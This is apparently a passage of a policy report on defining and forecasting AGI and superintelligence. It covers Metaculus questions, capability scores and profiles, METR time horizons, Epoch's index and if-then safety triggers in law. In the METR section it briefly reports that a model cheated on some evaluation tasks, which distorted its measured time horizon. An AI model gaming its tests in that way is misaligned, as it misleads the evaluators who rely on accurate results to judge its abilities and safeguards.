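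Letting the panel decide gives the forecast a definite outcome, but also changes what people are forecasting. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks the panel will argue about it until 2040 should answer 2040. The institute itself once confused a forecast of AI progress with a forecast of the panel's judgment, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which announced the panel. It had reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, then corrected this to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" as the best description. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% would choose it, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

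### Two questions about AGI on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, lists tests that a single system has to pass, to avoid relying on opinion. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and a stricter one about the first "general" AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) lists the weak conditions, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has a February 2026 copy of the strict ones.

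| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test like that of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | At least 600 on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam; a set of language puzzles | An average of at least 90% on questions from many academic subjects; programming problems |
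| Other skills | The 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge | Assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions |
| Median forecast, second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Metaculus's two questions about when general AI will arrive were both still open in the second half of 2026, with median forecasts three years apart. In 2021 Astral Codex Ten described the easier question as a forecast of the "first AGI", but Metaculus now uses "weakly general" for the same four tests. This is the opposite of inflation, because the label for passing those tests has become weaker.

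Forecasts for weakly general AI have moved both earlier and later. The median was 2050 in early 2020 and later moved up to January 2026, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported. That month passed without a result. The median was 10 November 2027 in a November 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and 23 June 2028 on Metaculus in June 2026, before it moved earlier again, to September 2027. Forecasters were therefore pushing the date back for a few years while AI was improving very quickly.

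The most likely explanation is the detailed wording of the conditions. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, noted that AI had arguably met three of the four conditions and that only the old Atari game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). But that count relied on GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the language puzzles and GPT-4 for the exam, whereas the question requires one system to meet all four conditions. The exam condition also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT papers, which a company may be unable or unwilling to confirm. The Loebner Prize has also become a poor reference point, and Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* as "Ambiguous".

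These obstacles have little to do with general intelligence, so the forecast now depends partly on when someone tests a suitable model on a 1984 video game.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the stricter question is too strict in one way and too lax in another. It is too strict because it requires robotics, which has been lagging behind, and too lax because a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs or any original science. Sarma and colleagues suspect that questions with concrete conditions tend to produce earlier dates than broad ones, since narrow targets are easier to reach. This is plausible for the exam questions, but the model Ferrari test pushes the date later.

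Metaculus forecasters also expect the first superintelligent AI 28 months after the first weakly general one. Counting from September 2027, their date for weakly general AI, this gives January 2030, ten months before their date for the first "general" AI. The comparison is rough because it adds medians, and many more people answered the AGI questions than the one about superintelligence. Still, the forecast dates would be out of order on a scale that ranked superintelligence above "general" AI. This may be because the definition of "general" AI includes building the car, which a superintelligence without a robotic body could not do.

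Forecasters still disagree when AGI is defined by precise conditions. Using Metaculus's stricter definition, 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, a forecasting team called Samotsvety gave about the same chance by 2029. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains some of the gap, and Samotsvety's members were already more interested in AI. Sarma and colleagues similarly found that people in the same organisation, with the same training and data, often reach very different conclusions.

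### Why the definitions have come apart

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that the exact definition of AGI used to matter much less because people expected AI to improve evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human. If it had, a system would have met the different definitions at roughly the same time, whether they required it to match people at most tasks, outperform them at paid work or learn new skills as efficiently as they do. But AI's abilities have turned out to be "jagged", far above the human level in some areas and far below it in others, so a system may meet one definition years before it meets another.

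Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. From far away, pointing at the cloud is enough to indicate a direction. Today's systems are inside it, past some people's definitions of AGI and well short of others', so the term no longer indicates a clear direction.

Because AI gains abilities unevenly, people can agree on when each ability will arrive and still disagree on when AGI will. For example, Ana and Ben might expect the same five abilities on the same dates. If Ana's definition of AGI requires most of them, meaning three, and Ben's requires all five, Ana will forecast AGI earlier.

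| Ability | If progress is uneven | If progress is even |
|---|---|---|
| Writing professional software without help | 2027 | 2030 |
| Doing any office task that takes up to a day | 2028 | 2030 |
| Managing a project for several months | 2030 | 2031 |
| Learning a new job through experience | 2033 | 2031 |
| Developing original scientific theories | 2036 | 2032 |
| **Ana's date for AGI** | **2030** | **2031** |
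| **Ben's date for AGI** | **2036** | **2032** |

The average date for the five abilities is the same in both columns. Ana's and Ben's forecasts differ by only one year if progress is even, but by six if it is uneven. In the uneven case, a journalist might call Ana an optimist and Ben a sceptic, although they agree about everything that will happen. Aguilera Briones expects that evidence about capabilities will not be enough to end disputes over AGI, and it couldn't end this one because Ana and Ben have no factual disagreement.

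Toner would drop "AGI" but keep "superintelligence" for now, because it still describes something far enough beyond present systems to indicate a direction. That may be too hopeful, since companies already use "medical superintelligence" and "personal superintelligence" to describe products.

### Legg's and Hassabis's dates

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's AGI forecast is easy to misread without his definitions. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his two grades of AGI. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane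 Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

Demis Hassabis uses only one grade, a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, so he can propose rediscovering general relativity as a test. At the start of 2026 he thought such a system could arrive in five years, as Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*. By October he expected it within two to three years and said he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

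Legg's AGI forecast is earlier than Hassabis's, but it appears to be later when similar definitions are compared. Legg expects minimal AGI by the end of 2027, while Hassabis expects AGI in late 2028 or 2029. Hassabis's definition is much closer to Legg's full AGI, which Legg has said would follow minimal AGI by three to six years. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, at least a year later than Hassabis expects. This comparison is approximate because Legg gave the three-to-six-year interval before the latest forecast and may have shortened it since.

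Legg's forecast is the easier of the two to score because it has a probability and a deadline. Scoring it still requires a list of the tasks that people "typically" perform and someone other than Legg to check them.

### Forecasting named milestones

Toner advises people who expect AI to change everything at some point to say which development will cause the change. Examples include AI that fully automates AI research, AI that adapts to new work as well as people do, and AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

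The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of such steps. Todd gives the definitions:

- An Automated Coder can replace the whole software engineering staff of a project that is building AGI.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can fully automate AI research and development.
- A Superintelligent AI Researcher is ahead of the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.
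- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first two definitions name a job, so forecasters can at least argue about the same thing. *AI 2027* gave about a 25% chance that superhuman coders would arrive in 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, and Todd gives a 25% chance that AI will automate AI research before 2029. The last two again require forecasters to decide what "virtually all cognitive tasks" are, which is difficult. The definition of superintelligence is unusually exact about how far ahead the system must be, but testers have no unit of general ability for measuring whether one gap is twice another.

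Defining a milestone by a specific job doesn't guarantee agreement on whether AI has reached it either. Anthropic has such a milestone for automated research, and the company and its evaluators could not settle from the evidence of July 2026 whether its models had crossed it. Todd suggests a more precise definition, under which AI has automated research if removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the human researchers. No company would run that experiment, but its staff might be able to estimate the result.

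Forecasts work best when the milestone has a number attached. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted when AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public, and a published test will show which group was closest. Such forecasts can also be accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked a survey's predictions of scores on five tests related to AI research and found that the median forecasts were mostly right. But those forecasts looked only about a year ahead, while forecasts of AGI often cover decades.

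A test that is easy to score today may be irrelevant by the time a system passes it. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and the Atari condition on Metaculus shows how a criterion can lose relevance when a question stays open longer. People who write long-range questions have to choose between a precise event that may stop mattering and an important one that judges may never agree has happened.

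### What separate milestones leave out

Todd wants people to be more precise but also gives a good reason for having a broad term. AI that lacks some important human abilities remains a tool that makes people more productive. But AI that could do almost everything people do would be more like a huge number of new workers, or even a new species, and might bring explosive economic growth or leave humans without power. On this view, the important event is AI having all these abilities together, and a list of dates for separate abilities does not show when that will happen.

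Suppose a project takes ten hours of human work, and AI learns to do nine of them almost instantly. A person still has to do the last hour, so the same staff can finish at most ten times as many projects. Once AI can do that hour too, the number of staff no longer limits output. In this example, the final ability raises output far more than any earlier one, which a list of milestones would not show.

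Forecasters can't calculate the chance of reaching several milestones from the chance of reaching each one alone. If three milestones each have a 50% chance of happening by 2032, the chance that all three happen by then could be anything from zero to 50%. It is 12.5% if they are independent, and 50% if either all three happen by then or none do.

One broad alternative is "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky, a researcher and former grant-maker, defined as AI that causes a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The term includes systems that are brilliant at science but poor at most other jobs, which a definition of AGI might miss. But it doesn't specify which abilities would cause such a change, and judges might recognise the change only years after it began.

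A forecaster who cares about a combination of abilities can list them and ask when a single system will have them all, as Metaculus did with its AGI questions. The tests it chose are now dated, but a better list, fixed in advance and judged by people without a stake in the result, would keep most of what is useful about a broad label.

Even a good list of tests settles only when AI reaches the top tier, and some forecasts are about what happens afterwards. Metaculus asks about the world five years after AGI, and the median of 35 forecasts for annual economic growth is 7.4%, with the middle half ranging from 3.4% to 11.6%. The missing upper limit does matter for these forecasts, because two people who agree on exactly when AI will pass every test could still give very different answers if one imagines a system slightly better than the first AGI and the other imagines a superintelligence.

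## Alternatives to an open-ended tier: capped scores, ability profiles and continuous measures

Distinguishing systems within a top tier requires a finer measure than the tier. Researchers have proposed scores capped at the human level, profiles that report each ability separately, and continuous measures that keep rising as systems improve.

### A score that stops at the human level

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They express this as a percentage using Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. They select ten broad abilities, make each worth 10%, and equate 100% with AGI.

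| Ability (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
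| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their project's website in August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out.

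Because each ability is worth at most 10%, excelling at one can't make up for completely lacking another. A system might prove theorems no mathematician can prove, meet the adult standard on eight other abilities, and be unable to store new memories. It would get 10% for mathematics, 80% for the eight others and nothing for memory storage, for a total of 90%. Without the cap, someone who rated its mathematics at five times the adult standard could award 50% for it and report a total of 130%. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss a system that scores 90% with no memory storage, and compare its condition to amnesia because it would have to relearn the background to its work in every conversation.

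Below the cap, a 5% gain in hearing raises the total as much as a 5% gain in memory storage, though the memory gain may matter far more to users. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

They also acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. If a company gave knowledge, language and mathematics 20% each and divided the remaining 40% equally among the other seven abilities, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 74% without any change to the model. But as long as every ability has some weight, a system can reach 100% only with full marks on all ten. A claim of AGI is therefore harder to inflate than the total score, unless people start treating 90% as close enough.

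Grading is the weaker point, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples but do not supply a fixed test. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date when one benchmark saturates and makes it harder for companies to train on the answers. But a generous grader and a strict one can give the same system different scores. Although the scale has an upper limit, a company that graded its own model could still inflate the result.

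The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100% represents mastery of everything the tasks cover, which many university graduates lack.

A capped scale can't measure anything above its cap. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so the OpenAI system that proved the Navier–Stokes result in 2026 could not have scored higher in that subject. Hendrycks and colleagues keep "superintelligence" as a separate term with Bostrom's definition, and their score does not measure it. The cap doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a system has reached the human level, but anyone interested in what happens afterwards is still left with an open-ended tier.

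### Profiles instead of totals

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes leaving out a total score. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others.

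Their test procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and go through an independent audit.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms.

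Burnell and colleagues think earlier proposals, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people, and the second step addresses this gap. It also introduces another reference group, a general sample of people. Morris, Dafoe and Legg worked on both this framework and Levels of AGI, but Levels of AGI compares systems with skilled adults. A general sample makes sense for faculties such as attention, which don't require professional training, but a system at the 90th percentile of one group may be far from the 90th percentile of the other.

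Burnell and colleagues describe several possible profiles but don't make any of them the threshold for AGI. In one, a system scores above the human median on all ten faculties, which would make it more consistently capable than most of the people it was compared with. Half of those people score above the median on any single faculty, but far fewer do on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one in eleven would.

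Percentiles still can't measure improvement beyond the best person in the sample, but in an ability profile each faculty reaches that limit separately. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate. A profile can at least show which faculties have reached the limit, which a single label of "superhuman" would hide.

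So far the framework has profiles of three hypothetical systems but no results for real ones. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academics to fill them.

Even with good tests, people could change a system's profile by changing what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools. They admit that this makes intelligence depend on the surrounding software, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, regard very long working memory as an inefficient workaround for missing long-term memory, and web search as a way to hide unreliable recall. A system that keeps good notes might therefore do well on memory under the first framework and badly under the second. The dispute over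 GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores was also about what counts as part of the system.

The OECD publishes another kind of profile, the AI Capability Indicators, which are still in beta. They cover nine domains, including object manipulation and robotics, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out. Each domain has five levels, defined by written descriptions instead of percentiles. On the language scale, for example, Level 1 covers keyword search, while a Level 5 system can learn any language from a small sample and handle tone and humour.

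The OECD's levels rank kinds of work rather than how well a system does the work, so a narrow program can't move up the scale just by getting better at an easy kind of problem. Some automated planning programs are superhuman at logistics, yet the OECD's experts put them at Level 2 for problem solving because somebody has to state the problem in technical terms first.

Level 5 is harder to judge. In social interaction it requires "unlimited, adaptive social memory" and "flawless contextual alignment", which no human has, so a strict judge would never award it and nobody could prove a lenient judge wrong. The OECD labels Level 5 of the problem-solving scale "aspirational" and states in the description that the ability is beyond current technology. Because that statement rates current technology instead of defining the level, it will need rewriting once it stops being true. The ratings are already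 old, dating from the time of ChatGPT 4o, which the OECD put at Level 2 for social interaction. It placed the leading language models at about Level 3 for language and wrote that they struggled with reasoning, which is out of date given what models achieved in mathematics in 2026.

### Whether general ability is one quantity

An ability profile is worth compiling only if the abilities in it can vary independently. In people they are only partly independent, and someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called g, the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation in scores between people, typically 40–60%.

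In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) repeated the exercise with AI models instead of people and benchmarks instead of mental tests. The share of variation that the general factor accounts for depends on how closely the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, that share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With five benchmarks, the share is 92% when r is 0.9 and 77% when r is 0.71.

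Krakauer found that a general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released in the following six months. He attributes the drop to companies beginning to specialise, for example in code or long chains of reasoning, after they had all been building larger versions of the same kind of model. On this view, researchers should map the separate dimensions of a system's ability instead of asking how generally intelligent it is.

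The evidence for a "fall" is weak. Each group contained only seven models, and Krakauer's statistical test did not confirm a second factor in either group. Saturation may also explain some of the decline, because when the best models all score near the maximum, the small differences left between them are mostly noise. The 77% figure is still well above the human one, so a single number summarised the AI models of 2024 better than g summarises people, though perhaps less well than it had a year earlier.

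But a strong general factor does not mean that models are generally capable. The calculation uses only differences between models, so a weakness they all share has no effect on it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage. If every model did, the general factor could still be close to 100%, even though none of them remembered anything from one day to the next. Finding such a gap requires comparing models with people or with a list of required tasks.

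### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR avoids tiers by measuring how long a task an AI system can complete, where the length is the time a human expert would need. This is the system's time horizon. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, experts in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempted most of the tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then ran each AI system six times on every task and fitted a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

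p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t. b sets how quickly this chance falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the chance is 50%.

METR put h at 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply that b is about 0.8, and the formula then gives horizons for other success rates.

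| Success rate required | GPT-5's time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

METR does not publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A company's press office will prefer the top row of such a table, while a hospital may care only about the bottom row.

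The unit is easy to misread in other ways. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than an experienced employee would.

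### When the tasks are too short

A time horizon has no highest tier, but the length of the available tasks limits how well it can be measured. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to guess how long a person would take.

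If a system's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its measured rate is 5 percentage points with 100 independent tasks and 22 points with five. On a curve as shallow as GPT-5's, an error of that size, such as mistaking 50% for 72%, changes the estimated horizon by a factor of three. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The choice of scoring rule can matter even more. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. According to R&D World, the horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures (METR's normal rule), more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were left out. The interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five working years. METR did not consider any of these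 numbers robust.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. On 20 November 2026 it released the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months (*METR Time Horizons*).

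The working-week horizon applies to tasks whose results a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated 80% horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. Some of the gap may arise because Naam estimated the horizons from another index instead of using METR's measurements. But the gap is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier work.

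Longer tasks will help for a while, but timing people on them will get more expensive. For a month-long task, METR has to pay each person for a month. A task that no person or team could finish has no human completion time, so the measure will eventually stop working, as percentiles do, though much later.

### Linking benchmarks into one index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index is a continuous measure that does not refer to people. It combines many benchmarks by giving each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it, and scores should rise with ability along an S-shaped curve.

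Models that have taken more than one test link those tests on a common scale. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 90%. On a hard test, B scores 10% and model C scores 50%. If both tests have equally steep curves, B is as far above A as C is above B. C is therefore twice as far above A as B is, even though A and C never took the same test. This lets the index continue after a benchmark saturates, as long as a harder one overlaps with it.

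Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch's figures up to August 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

Most of the leading models' intervals overlap. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 161 and 162, so the order of the top four could easily be wrong. The S-shaped curve makes the ranking even less certain near the top of a test. There, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as one from 50% to 91%, but a few questions with wrong answer keys would hide the first improvement.

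It is hard to base a premature claim of AGI on an index like this, because no score represents the human level. For the same reason, a score of 162 doesn't show whether a model could do a particular job. The index also measures only what its benchmarks cover, and companies can raise a model's score by training it for those benchmarks. Past scores can change too, which is a small redefinition that anyone can see. Epoch AI elsewhere gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 155.1, compared with 154.6 in the figures used here, probably because it recalculates every score when it adds results.

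### Adding another tier, and what each measure is good for

The simplest repair would be to keep the present tiers and add one. On the DeepMind scale, Level 6 could begin at the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI. But nobody can test whether a system meets that standard, so companies could dispute the new boundary as easily as they dispute what counts as AGI.

| Measure | What happens at the top | Easiest way to inflate the result |
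|---|---|---|
| Capped score | Every system that meets the standard gets 100% | Lenient grading |
| Ability profile | Each faculty reaches its own limit | Counting outside tools; advertising only the best faculties |
| Time horizon | Estimates become very uncertain, then human times run out | Quoting a low success rate; using tidy tasks |
| Linked index | Continues while new, harder tests overlap with old ones | Training for the benchmarks |
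| Extra tier | The new top tier is open-ended | Vague entry conditions |

A profile is the best of these for describing a system. A buyer who needs an assistant that remembers clients can look up a system's memory score, which a total, an index or a tier would hide. An extra tier is easier to remember than a profile but adds only one more category.

Continuous measures serve forecasters better because they show how fast capabilities are changing, not only when they cross one threshold. METR used Epoch's index to estimate that Anthropic's capabilities had recently been advancing about twice as fast as before (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). After that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all moved to expecting a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). One of them had previously put the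 chance of such a researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

The same estimate shows why a continuous measure makes a poor trigger on its own. METR's plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. A range that wide is still useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show whether a rule that takes effect at exactly double the pace should apply, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold. Such a rule also has to specify what happens when the estimate is inconclusive.

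A capped score works better as a trigger when the question is whether a system has reached the human level. Microsoft and OpenAI could have written the ten abilities, the tests and the graders into their contract, which would have left far less to argue about than "most economically valuable work". But a capped score would be a bad trigger for safety rules. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI able to create pandemic pathogens or attack power grids could arrive before or after AGI, so a model that scores 60% could still be dangerous, and even a score of 100% wouldn't show which safeguards it needs.

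## Whether obligations should depend on levels or on specific triggers

A rule can tie a duty to a level, as in "Developers must strictly control artificial superintelligence." It can also tie the duty to something people can observe, as in "If an evaluator finds that a model can break into well-protected computer systems without human help, its developer must not release it until the evaluator has approved the safeguards." People who disagree about whether the model is superintelligent might still agree that it broke into such systems, and the second rule specifies who must then do what.

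Microsoft and OpenAI moved towards observable conditions when they replaced AGI with dates in their contract. Safety rules are harder to tie to dates, because nobody knows when a model will become dangerous.

### If-then commitments

Policy researchers call rules of this form if-then commitments, a term Karnofsky (2024) credits to an earlier paper. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* gives the general pattern: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they aren't. In 2023 he worked with METR on the ideas behind companies' safety frameworks, most of which follow this pattern. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.

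A complete commitment needs a trigger, a test, a safeguard, a deadline and a judge. Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons.

| Part | In the weapons example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The model could advise an attacker well enough to give a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The attacker has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise |
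| Test | Ideally, ask novices to make the weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many succeed |
| Safeguard | Determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal the model |
| Deadline | Before the developer deploys the model, or even stores it |
| Judge | The company at first, with outside auditors; later, regulators |

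The ideal test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons would involve making and releasing real ones, so nobody can run it. Testers could ask people to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, but that is slow and expensive. Most tests just ask the model questions about biology. A model that answers them badly would probably give poor advice, so a low score is reassuring. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because making a weapon takes more than textbook knowledge. A sensible rule would therefore start with the questions and require the laboratory study only for models that score high.

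Tests take time and can miss abilities, so Karnofsky recommends a buffer, with safeguards taking effect when a model gets close to the trigger.

He also thinks if-then commitments can bring together people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects dangerous models next year will want the safeguards ready, while someone who expects them in fifty years, or never, can accept the same rule because it should require little beyond testing until they arrive. A rule about AGI could in principle be acceptable to both sides too, but they would still have to agree on when AGI had arrived.

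### The main kinds of trigger

Lawmakers and companies have tried, or proposed, several kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Rule | What it requires | Who decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | EU AI Act: more than 10²⁵ operations in training | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | In force |
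| Computing power and revenue | California's SB 53: more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models | State attorney general, who can sue | In force |
| Size of the company | FRONTIER Act: more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years | An outside assessment every six months | Licensed verifier | Bill in Congress |
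| Dangerous ability | OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity | Safeguards during development | OpenAI | Company policy |
| Incident | SB 53: a critical safety incident | Tell the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State authorities | In force |
| Imminent catastrophic risk | Anthropic's draft bill | A court may block the model | Federal court | Draft |
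| Event | Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days without using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Anthropic | Voluntary experiment |

Computing power has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. For an ordinary language model, training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of word fragments it trains on. A model with 200 billion values that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the European threshold.

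The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This level is open-ended, and the bar for entering it rises whenever the best models improve. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the compute threshold. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

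SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold ten times higher and also counts later rounds of training. Most of its duties concern disclosure. Anthropic endorsed the law before it passed, noting that companies would have to honour their published commitments or pay penalties. Each company still writes its own framework, so the law makes the company's promises binding but specifies little about their content. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that disclosure was no longer enough. It proposed a federal law covering models above 10²⁵ operations from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research and development, as Quartz (2026) reported.

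*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The act bases its main categories on developers' revenue and spending. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that a developer above the higher threshold must hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety practices adequately reduce catastrophic risk. Accountants can check revenue and spending much more easily than anyone can check general intelligence. But these figures measure a company's size, and a smaller company could also build a dangerous model.

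Incidents are the most direct evidence of danger, but they come late. Obligations triggered by incidents also need a narrow definition of "incident". The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, counts a "loss-of-control scenario" as an incident. Read literally, this includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, such as a chatbot that writes 120 words when a user asked for 100. The definition does little harm in the bill, where officials would mainly use it to decide what to look for when they test models. But a law that required a shutdown after every such incident would force chatbots to shut down over routine errors.

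### Showing a court that disaster is imminent

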